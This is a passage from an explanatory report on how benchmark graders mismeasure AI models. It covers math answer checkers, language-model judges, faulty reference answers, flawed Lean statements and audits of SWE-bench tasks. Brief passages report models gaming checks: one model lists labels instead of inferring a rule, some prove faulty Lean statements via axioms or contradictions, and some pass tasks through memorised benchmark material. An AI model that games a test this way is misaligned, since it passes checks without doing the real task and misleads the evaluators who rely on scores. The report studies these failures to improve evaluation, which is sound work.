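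Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration, although earlier accounts blamed checker failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. For example, the configuration rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a line break followed it. The 93.0% share is high partly because half of the audit's rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. But the configuration rejected 37.2% of these rewrites and only about 3% of the others, so it does handle spaces and punctuation poorly, which is easy to fix.

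The cascade, by contrast, failed to accept equivalent answers only when the software could not parse them. About half of these answers were unreduced fractions. A benchmark would still mark them wrong, but the remedy is a better parser rather than a better comparison method.

The cascade was also the only configuration that accepted answers that were off by one. It always did so when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and never below that, because its numeric tolerance is relative and lets an answer differ from the reference by up to one part in 10,000 (10⁻⁴).

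| Reference answer | Allowed difference | Reference plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.05 | Rejected |
| 5,000 | 5,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.5 | Rejected |
| 10,000 | 10,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 1 | Accepted |
| 250,000 | 250,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 25 | Accepted |

A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals. In a counting problem, however, 10,001 is wrong if the answer is 10,000, and off-by-one errors are common. The cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers overall, but that rate depends on how many large numbers the audit contained, and it would be zero on AIME. Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix the problem.

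Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them. A checker that cannot handle a full stop inside the box does not lower the score of a model that never writes one there. The audit therefore shows where checkers fail, but its rejection rates do not estimate b, the false-negative rate on real outputs.

### Error rates on real outputs

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured that rate on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. GPT-4o decided whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how often each of three checkers rejected correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning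 model at the time.

| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

VERL's checker mostly compares strings, and it rejects 14% of correct responses on the mathematics datasets. The other two can interpret LaTeX and reject 7 or 8%. Huang and colleagues give 14% in their introduction as the average for rule-based checkers, but that figure is for VERL alone.

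The dataset matters more than the choice between the two better checkers. In one rejected response, the model gave the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, while the reference gave the equivalent binomial coefficient, C(n, 4). In another, the model wrote 45° and the reference was π/4. Answers that can be written in several forms are more common in harder problems, and many general science answers contain words or units.

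The checkers rarely accepted wrong answers. Their *precision*, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was at least 0.98 in every case and usually close to 1. Unlike the false-positive rate a, precision also depends on how many responses are correct. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and accepted 87.7% of correct responses. If 80% of the responses were correct, a would be about 4%, so the false-positive rate can be noticeable even with a precision near 0.99 when a model is usually right.

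Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of correct responses from stronger models, averaging 8% for two reasoning models and less for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complicated problems that only the stronger models solve. If so, such a checker understates the better model's lead.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined answers rejected by PRIME's checker, another rule-based program. They sampled four responses from a smaller DeepSeek model to each of more than 250,000 problems, and kept 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models then judged these responses again, and both considered 87,000 (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake.

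The abstract of *TinyV* gives 38% as a share of all model responses, but it is a share of *rejected* responses. There were about a million responses in total. If the checker accepted nearly all the others, b would be roughly 10%, or somewhat more if many responses contained no box. This agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes. These are some of their examples:

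| Class | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Differences in language were the most common, followed by formatting and notation. Some of these are arguably not checker errors. An examiner who had asked for an exact value would reject 85.71, and Math-Verify deliberately rejects k < −5 for the interval. *TinyV* lists 1.3% as a correct answer when the reference is 1.27%. A stricter standard would lower the 38.5% figure, but nobody has measured by how much.

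False negatives also tend to recur on the same problems, which suggests that they are partly systematic. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

Developers have little published evidence to help them choose a checker. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared five before training their own models. They dropped Qwen's checker because it lost parts of expressions, such as the exponent in a², and PRIME's because it sometimes stalled. When they ran the other three on stored responses, the original MATH checker and DeepScaleR's both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify, which they adopted. They give no error rates, and their first step relied on a small sample read by hand. Huang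 and colleagues measured error rates and found Qwen's checker about as good as Math-Verify.

He and colleagues also report that they had to put the reference answer in a box before passing it to Math-Verify, because the library could otherwise change the expression while parsing it. An error in parsing the reference answer affects the grading of every response to the problem.

### The leaderboard that changed its checker

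In February 2025, Hugging Face applied Math-Verify to all 3,751 models ever submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's mathematics section used 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. The old checker required the set closing phrase and could not handle many intervals, matrices or percentages even when it found the answer. It also read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0.

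The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra answers are sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra category. Gains also differed widely between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually boxed their answers and the old checker could not parse boxed answers.

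Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, ahead of the Qwen derivatives. In the overall ranking, which combined several benchmarks, the first four places stayed the same, but there were large changes further down. The leaderboard is no longer active and its models are long outdated, but it remains the largest demonstration of how much changing the checker can alter a ranking.

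The maintainers had at first defended the old rule. When ChuckMcSneed reported that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had received no credit for correct answers, they replied that the prompt included worked examples with the closing phrase, so the benchmark also tested whether a model could learn a format from examples. They had noticed that models with heavy instruction training were losing that ability. But readers cannot tell from a single score whether a model got the mathematics wrong or failed to use the closing phrase.

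Most of the gains probably came from correcting false negatives, given the precision Huang and colleagues measured. Hugging Face's evidence for this is weaker. It describes Math-Verify in its documentation as the most accurate checker because it gives the highest score on MATH, 13.28%, compared with 12.88% for Qwen's checker and 8.02% for the old one. A higher score shows only that a checker accepts more answers, and Hugging Face does not report how many wrong answers it accepted. One entry in its table of repaired extractions gives the result 4 for a boxed 41, which may be a misprint or a bug.

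### When training changes the format

A format-sensitive checker can also mismeasure a model's progress. *Scorer Choice* re-scored Qwen3-8B after training it to give shorter answers. The trained model wrote plainer formulas and more often used the "Answer:" line that the prompt requested. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest checker but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify.

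The first change comes mostly from the new format, so it is not strong evidence about mathematical ability. Neither is the second, much of which arose because Math-Verify could not extract some plain answers, such as a name or an unmarked fraction after "Answer:". When *Scorer Choice* added a second pass that put those answers in a box, the trained model regained 3.2 points and the original gained at most 0.7, which reduced the fall to less than one point.

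*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model whose score on MATH rose by about 35 points after training. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The increase in boxed answers accounts for 95% of the gain. Some of the additional boxed answers may be ones the model could already find before training but did not box, and others may come from problems on which it previously reached no answer. Separating the two would require regrading the unboxed responses with a more tolerant checker, which the study did not do.

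## Language-model judges, wrong reference answers and proof checkers

Rule-based checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. A common remedy is to ask a language model whether the answer means the same thing as the reference answer, which doesn't require it to solve the problem. This *model judge* gets the problem, the reference answer and either the extracted answer or the full response, and it labels the answer correct or incorrect.

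A good judge can recognise equivalences that algebra software would probably miss. In one problem from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, the reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, or n(n + 1)/3 rounded up, and GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, accepted it. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, needed two mathematicians and several language models to confirm that the two expressions are always equal.

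### What model judges get wrong

Model judges also make mistakes that rule-based checkers avoid. Gupta and Joshi report a study led by Cai that compared the two on MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table shows how those rates would change a true score of 60%. The last row assumes that the two graders err independently.

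| Grader | a | b | J | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 53.8% |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 63.7% |
| Checker, then judge if the checker rejects | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.65 | 72.4% |

The judge's score is closer to 60% than the checker's, but only because the judge's two kinds of error partly cancel. The judge would halve the gap between any two models' scores, while the checker would shrink it by about a tenth.

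Some systems use the judge only after a rule-based checker has rejected an answer, as in the last row. The judge can then only turn rejections into acceptances, so b falls and a rises. Here the combination is worse than the checker alone, because the checker wrongly rejected only 10.4% of correct answers, leaving few for the judge to recover. A judge with the same false-negative rate would be worth adding only if it accepted fewer than 9% of wrong answers.

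Better judges can pass that test. Xu and colleagues built a small model for this purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that using it in training raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points compared with using the checker alone. The model's false-positive rate is unreported.

One reward model, a model trained to score solutions, erred towards rejection, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Some judges, however, accept responses that are empty or contain only a stock phrase.

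*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many judges on 3,989 difficult questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model answered every question, and people labelled 45% of its answers correct. Judges trained specifically for grading were the most accurate but missed some valid answers written in unfamiliar ways. General-purpose models recognised more of these variants, and larger models did so especially well, but general-purpose models were also more likely to accept wrong answers. The best specialised judge, shown only the boxed answer, was right 89.07% of the time overall and 96.48% of the time in chemistry. If the overall figure weights the four subjects equally, the judge's results in the other three imply only about 79% in mathematics.

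### When the judge changes the ranking

Changing the judge can shift scores considerably without changing which model comes first. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, tested three models on 52 hard mathematics problems with several judges. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 between 34.6% and 48.1%, and Kimi K2 between 32.7% and 38.5%. Gemini always came first, but its lead was so large that this is a weak test of whether the choice of judge affects the ranking. The judges also answered the models' questions during each attempt, so changing the judge changed both the help the models received and the grading.

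The order did change in the study by Ballon and colleagues, where the models were closer in score. Two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, graded five models on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. Omni-Judge is a small model released with the benchmark. *Omni-MATH* (2024) had validated it by measuring its agreement with GPT-4o, whose verdicts the paper treated as the gold standard.

| Model | Score under GPT-5 mini | Score under Omni-Judge |
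|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93% | 83.43% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87% | 86.99% |
| GPT-5 | 84.53% | 83.47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.95% | 77.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29% | 74.93% |

Two mathematicians checked which judge was right in 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases that were not caused by errors in the dataset, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference was 1/2 + √93/6, although a rule-based checker with algebra software should match these easily.

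The two judges disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, but the scores they gave it differ by only 1.06 points, or about 44 problems. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. These disagreements nearly cancelled for GPT-5 but not for every model. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi 3.9 points higher. Using the same pair of error rates to correct all five models' scores would not remove such a difference.

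Larger judges seem to agree more often. After one open model had graded answers to the same 4,181 problems, two other open models graded them again in *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of judges disagreed on 3.4% to 5.8% of the answers, and more often on hard problems. Agreement does not prove that the verdicts are right, because judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

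### Wrong reference answers and unsuitable problems

Even a perfect judge of equivalence will reject a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85.

GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of pairs, but the reference answer listed only four. GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the reference answer as correct, so it marked the response wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it wrongly treated the infinite family as equivalent to the four pairs.

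Ballon and colleagues found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers among the 100 disagreements they examined. They did not systematically check the other reference answers, and wrong ones may be more common where judges disagree, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

They did check the problem statements. A mathematician went through all 4,428 twice, and the team edited 647 of them (14.6%), for example to repair the typesetting or restore missing information. They also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with a single answer and left them out of the 4,181 used above. Some of these problems have more than one tag:

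- **Proof (115 problems).** The problem asks for a proof, but the stored answer is only a short conclusion.
- **Image (61).** The original contest problem included a picture, which is usually missing from the dataset. GPT-5 replied to 28 of these problems that it lacked the information to solve them, and it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.
- **Estimate (54).** The contest gave points for getting close. In one problem, the exact count was 130,348 and GPT-5 estimated 143,498. The contest's formula would have given it 18.4 of 25 points, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong.
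- **Unusable (25).** These include duplicates, empty entries and problems that state their own solution.

The models answered only the cleaned versions of the problems, so the study does not show how much the cleaning itself changed their scores.

Some reference answers are correct except for a typo. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a problem in the OlympiadBench collection whose full solution ends with y = ½√x, but whose stored final answer is "½, √x". A rule-based checker will reject the correct answer, though a model judge might recognize the stray comma as a typo.

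Errors are also common in benchmarks that experts wrote and vetted. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of mostly unpublished problems that range from undergraduate to research level. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often as an integer or an algebraic object, so notation should cause few disputes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review assisted by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes released on 12 June:

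| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after | 295 | 43 |

The FrontierMath v2 revision affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. One would expect this if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

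Such errors could have greatly lowered scores on Tier 4. If no model could pass its 19 flawed problems as originally written, the highest possible score was 31 out of 50, or 62%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An answer checker compares only a model's final answer with the reference answer, so it can't detect faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. For example, a model could reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which is an invalid method, and the checker would accept the answer. Accepting it is a false positive only if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning.

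One of the proof problems in Omni-MATH asks the model to prove or disprove that a certain circle exists. GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Proven: such a circle S exists". A more lenient judge would have accepted "True", but it would also have accepted that answer with a worthless proof, since neither judge would have assessed the proof that the problem asked for.

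In another case, a problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem statement at a contest in November 2023. GPT-5 gave the correct answer, 22, without access to the question papers. Ballon and colleagues suspect that contest material had leaked into the model's training data, in which case the answer is evidence of memory rather than mathematical ability.

Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer mismatch in a logic benchmark where models should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule assigns. Some models learned in training to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The labels were right, but the outputs were false positives because the benchmark was meant to test whether a model could find the rule.

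A judge that sees the full response can assess the reasoning too, and Li and colleagues include this option in their comparison. But the judge must then follow thousands of words of argument and can miss a faulty step.

### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A program called the *kernel* checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows as written, so a proof with a faulty step should not pass.

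Proof checking also works when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, all written in Lean. A model has to prove or disprove each within a fixed budget.

However, the kernel does not check that the theorem matches the original problem. Some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. Subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Suppose someone translates the rule (a − b) + b = a for natural numbers without requiring a to be at least as large as b. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, so the Lean statement is false and no model can prove it.

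A mistranslation can also make a problem easier. Some Lean statements omit part of the task, such as working out when an inequality becomes an equality. An early statement in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants for faults of this kind. Their programs flag risky patterns, such as division by a value that might be zero, and look for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. The search produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable proof that the statement was faulty.

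Neither number is an error rate. The 10,318 entries include several copies of the same benchmarks, one statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. Half of the 398 proven findings come from axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if the statement to be proved is itself an axiom, a model can complete the proof by citing it.

Different versions of a benchmark can have different faults. One early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, had 13 proven faults, while two other versions had none. Papers often do not specify the version, which makes their scores hard to compare.

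Correcting the statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, after which one small proving model solved three of them and another solved two. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 undergraduate-level problems in ProofNet, partly by reading a model's proofs to see whether they had exploited a flaw. Pass rates were lower on the corrected version because some of the original statements had been weaker than the problems they came from, and so easier to prove.

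The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20, Lean had a bug that could make it report success for a proof that had not gone through the normal kernel check. The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Careful human review does not catch every mistranslation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that were translated by hand and reviewed, then audited with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found translation mistakes for 11 of the 50 source papers. For another seven, the source paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. All the problems were fixed before release.

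Models can also raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the mismatches between problem and Lean statement, but only 24% of its reports were right. Sometimes a surprisingly easy proof reveals the mistake. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker statement than he had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until then.

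Lean can also check the reference answers of an ordinary benchmark. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite problems from GSM8K and MATH. Other models translate the rewritten problems into Lean and prove the answers, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The method produced new versions of 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems, but very few of the harder problems from AIME and Omni-MATH, which are difficult for current provers.

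*RePro* reports that every answer it kept is correct. This is partly true by definition, because it counts an answer as correct if the answer has a verified proof and matches the quantity the problem asks for. A language model decides whether the Lean statement matches the problem, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not formal verification. In a similar system cited by Gupta and Joshi, which translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them, only 84.5% of accepted answers were right.

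## Audits of repository benchmarks: tests that do not match the task

The hidden tests of a repository task can differ from its prompt, just as a Lean theorem can differ from the problem it is supposed to state. In SWE-bench, the prompt is an issue report and the tests come from the merged fix, neither of which was written for a benchmark. Several teams have therefore checked whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, match the prompts.

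### Why tests from a merged change grade poorly

In an open-source project, the person who fixes a bug usually writes the test as well. The test is written for that fix, so it can rely on anything the fix introduced, such as a new function or the exact wording of a message. This does no harm within the project, because anyone who later solves the problem differently can edit the test. A benchmark freezes the test and applies it to patches from models that were given neither the fix nor the discussion behind it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, gives this as a main reason why such tests are often too strict.

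To decide whether tests are too strict, Aggarwal and Hu consider competent developers who work in the repository and have read the prompt, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. If some of them could reasonably write a correct fix that fails the tests, the tests require more than the task does.

OpenAI's audit sorts the flaws into four main kinds:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Usual result |
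|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt leaves open | A correct patch fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits something that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer | A correct patch fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested change | An incomplete patch passes |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | A patch that follows the prompt fails |

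An earlier audit by OpenAI used "narrow tests" to mean overly strict tests that require a particular implementation, and "wide tests" to mean tests that require behavior an underspecified prompt doesn't mention. The distinction isn't always clear, and a task can have several flaws at once.

### Three tasks

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complains that it ignores type hints and wants a parameter declared as `a: str = None` to appear in the diagram as `a : String`. The reference patch does this with a new helper function, `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the prompt. If a model solves the problem inside an existing function, the import fails and the tests in that file never run. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks whose tests call a function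 introduced by the reference patch, but their filter did not remove this task.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover three issues, but the prompt describes only one. It concerns the function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers x whose n-th power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, 0 should be among the roots because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17. The original pull request dealt with all three issues, and its description also says that the function now supports composite moduli, meaning values of p that are not prime. OpenAI reports that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

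The third task, from SWE-bench Pro, is to write code that outputs a book's table of contents as text. The prompt specifies the format down to the spacing, and its example of a top-level entry has one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden test requires two spaces, so a model that follows the prompt's format exactly will fail.

### Choosing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew about such mismatches when it created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It had 93 Python developers screen a random 1,699 of the 2,294 original tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the prompt was and on how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either scale.

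The developers flagged 38.3% of the prompts as underspecified and 61.1% of the test sets as unfair. These and other problems led to the removal of 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous, yet pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 both passed it, which means that none of the three developers rated either task as seriously flawed. Flawed tasks can pass if individual developers often miss flaws. For example, if 60% of the original tasks were flawed, each developer noticed a flaw half the time, and nobody objected to a sound task, one flawed task in eight would escape all three developers. Those tasks would make up 7.5% of the original set and sound tasks 40%, so about 16% of the tasks left after screening would still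 be flawed. The share would be higher if some flaws were hard for everyone to see. The developers also weren't necessarily familiar with the projects, although they had time to study them.

Neither rating scale used in the screening covered whether the tests would accept a wrong patch. A developer who noticed this problem could only mention it in a free-text field.

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

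By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

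OpenAI published the results in February 2026. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 49 of these tasks and too wide in 26, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI reviewed, not all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected those tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such failures, so the sample probably contains a larger share of flawed tasks than the full benchmark. If the reviewers were right about all 82 tasks they flagged, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. This is a minimum because they did not examine the other 362.

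Aggarwal and Hu have since estimated how common overly strict tests are in the whole benchmark. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the prompt and tests for each task, and flagged a task only if both models judged the tests too strict. On tasks where the correct judgment was known, this method caught 89% of those whose tests human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. Adjusting for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen correction leaves that figure almost unchanged, but the known cases were mostly clear-cut, and the models may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

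The results also show that the selection effect is strong. The two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. The flaw rate an audit reports therefore depends heavily on how hard its sampled tasks are.

Aggarwal and Hu have evidence that the language model did not flag tasks as flawed simply because agents failed them. On average, the top submissions solved 31% of flagged tasks and 88% of the others, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 rejected patches, of which 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks in the same way, 29% of the rejected patches passed. Some of the 61% may therefore be wrong patches that passed because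 the new tests were weaker, but the difference suggests that many were correct.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI had earlier described its error rate as relatively low. These judgements are compatible, because flawed tasks make up a larger share of a model's failures as its score rises. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and 82 flawed tasks could account for most of those failures.

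### SWE-bench Pro and the second retreat

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, had introduced the benchmark with larger tasks and several measures against false negatives. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. People rewrote the problem descriptions and added requirements based on what the tests check. Where necessary, they also listed the class and function names that the tests use, a step that would have solved the problem in pylint-4551. The team ran each test set three times to remove flaky tests, and reviewers dropped tests that were too broad or irrelevant.

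Those measures reduce one kind of mismatch, but others can remain. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that Pro's creators acknowledge the tests can still reject valid alternatives. It adds that a detailed list of requirements changes the task, since following a specification is different from working out what to do from an issue report. The requirements can also contradict the tests, as happened with the table of contents.

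For its July 2026 audit, OpenAI started with an automatic filter that read the prompts, the tests and the attempts by models on all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways:

- Software agents examined each project, ran tests and studied the failed attempts. They did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
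- Five experienced engineers per task formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised these results as about 30%, which, unlike the 59.4%, is an estimate for the whole public set. It may well be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Other counts for the same 731 tasks are higher. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% for overly strict tests alone, although nobody has measured how often this method wrongly flags a sound Pro task. The revised edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). These counts do not all measure the same thing, because a task can need repair without producing wrong verdicts.

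OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its findings on the two benchmarks but not its labels for individual tasks. Without them, other researchers cannot check the judgements or calculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

By the time of the audit, the best pass rate on the public Pro tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the highest possible score should be about 70%, so this result looks impossible.

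The audit's own figures show how many broken tasks a model must have passed:

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score from solving all the other tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks whose main flaw was low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |

The minimum assumes that the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it passed about 109 of the 200 tasks that the agents counted as broken, or about 153 of the 249 that the engineers did. So a model can still pass some of the broken tasks.

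Some of the broken tasks are easy to pass because their low-coverage tests accept incomplete patches, but there are too few of these tasks to explain the score. Even if the model passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other flaws by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. The reviewers may have wrongly marked a few of those tasks as flawed.

A model can also pass an unfair test by making the same choice as the original developer. This is partly luck, but following the conventions in nearby code improves the odds. In Aggarwal and Hu's check on sound tasks, the four they wrongly flagged had tests that required details such as an exact error message or the order of a list, yet nearly all the top submissions passed. A strict test will accept many correct patches if it allows only one of two natural choices, but very few if it requires an unusual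 name.

The remaining explanation is memory. OpenAI first noticed signs of it on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. In one, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1, then implemented it. That knowledge could have come from Django's public release notes, which describe the parameter, rather than from the reference patch, and a programmer who knew the later version could have done the same.

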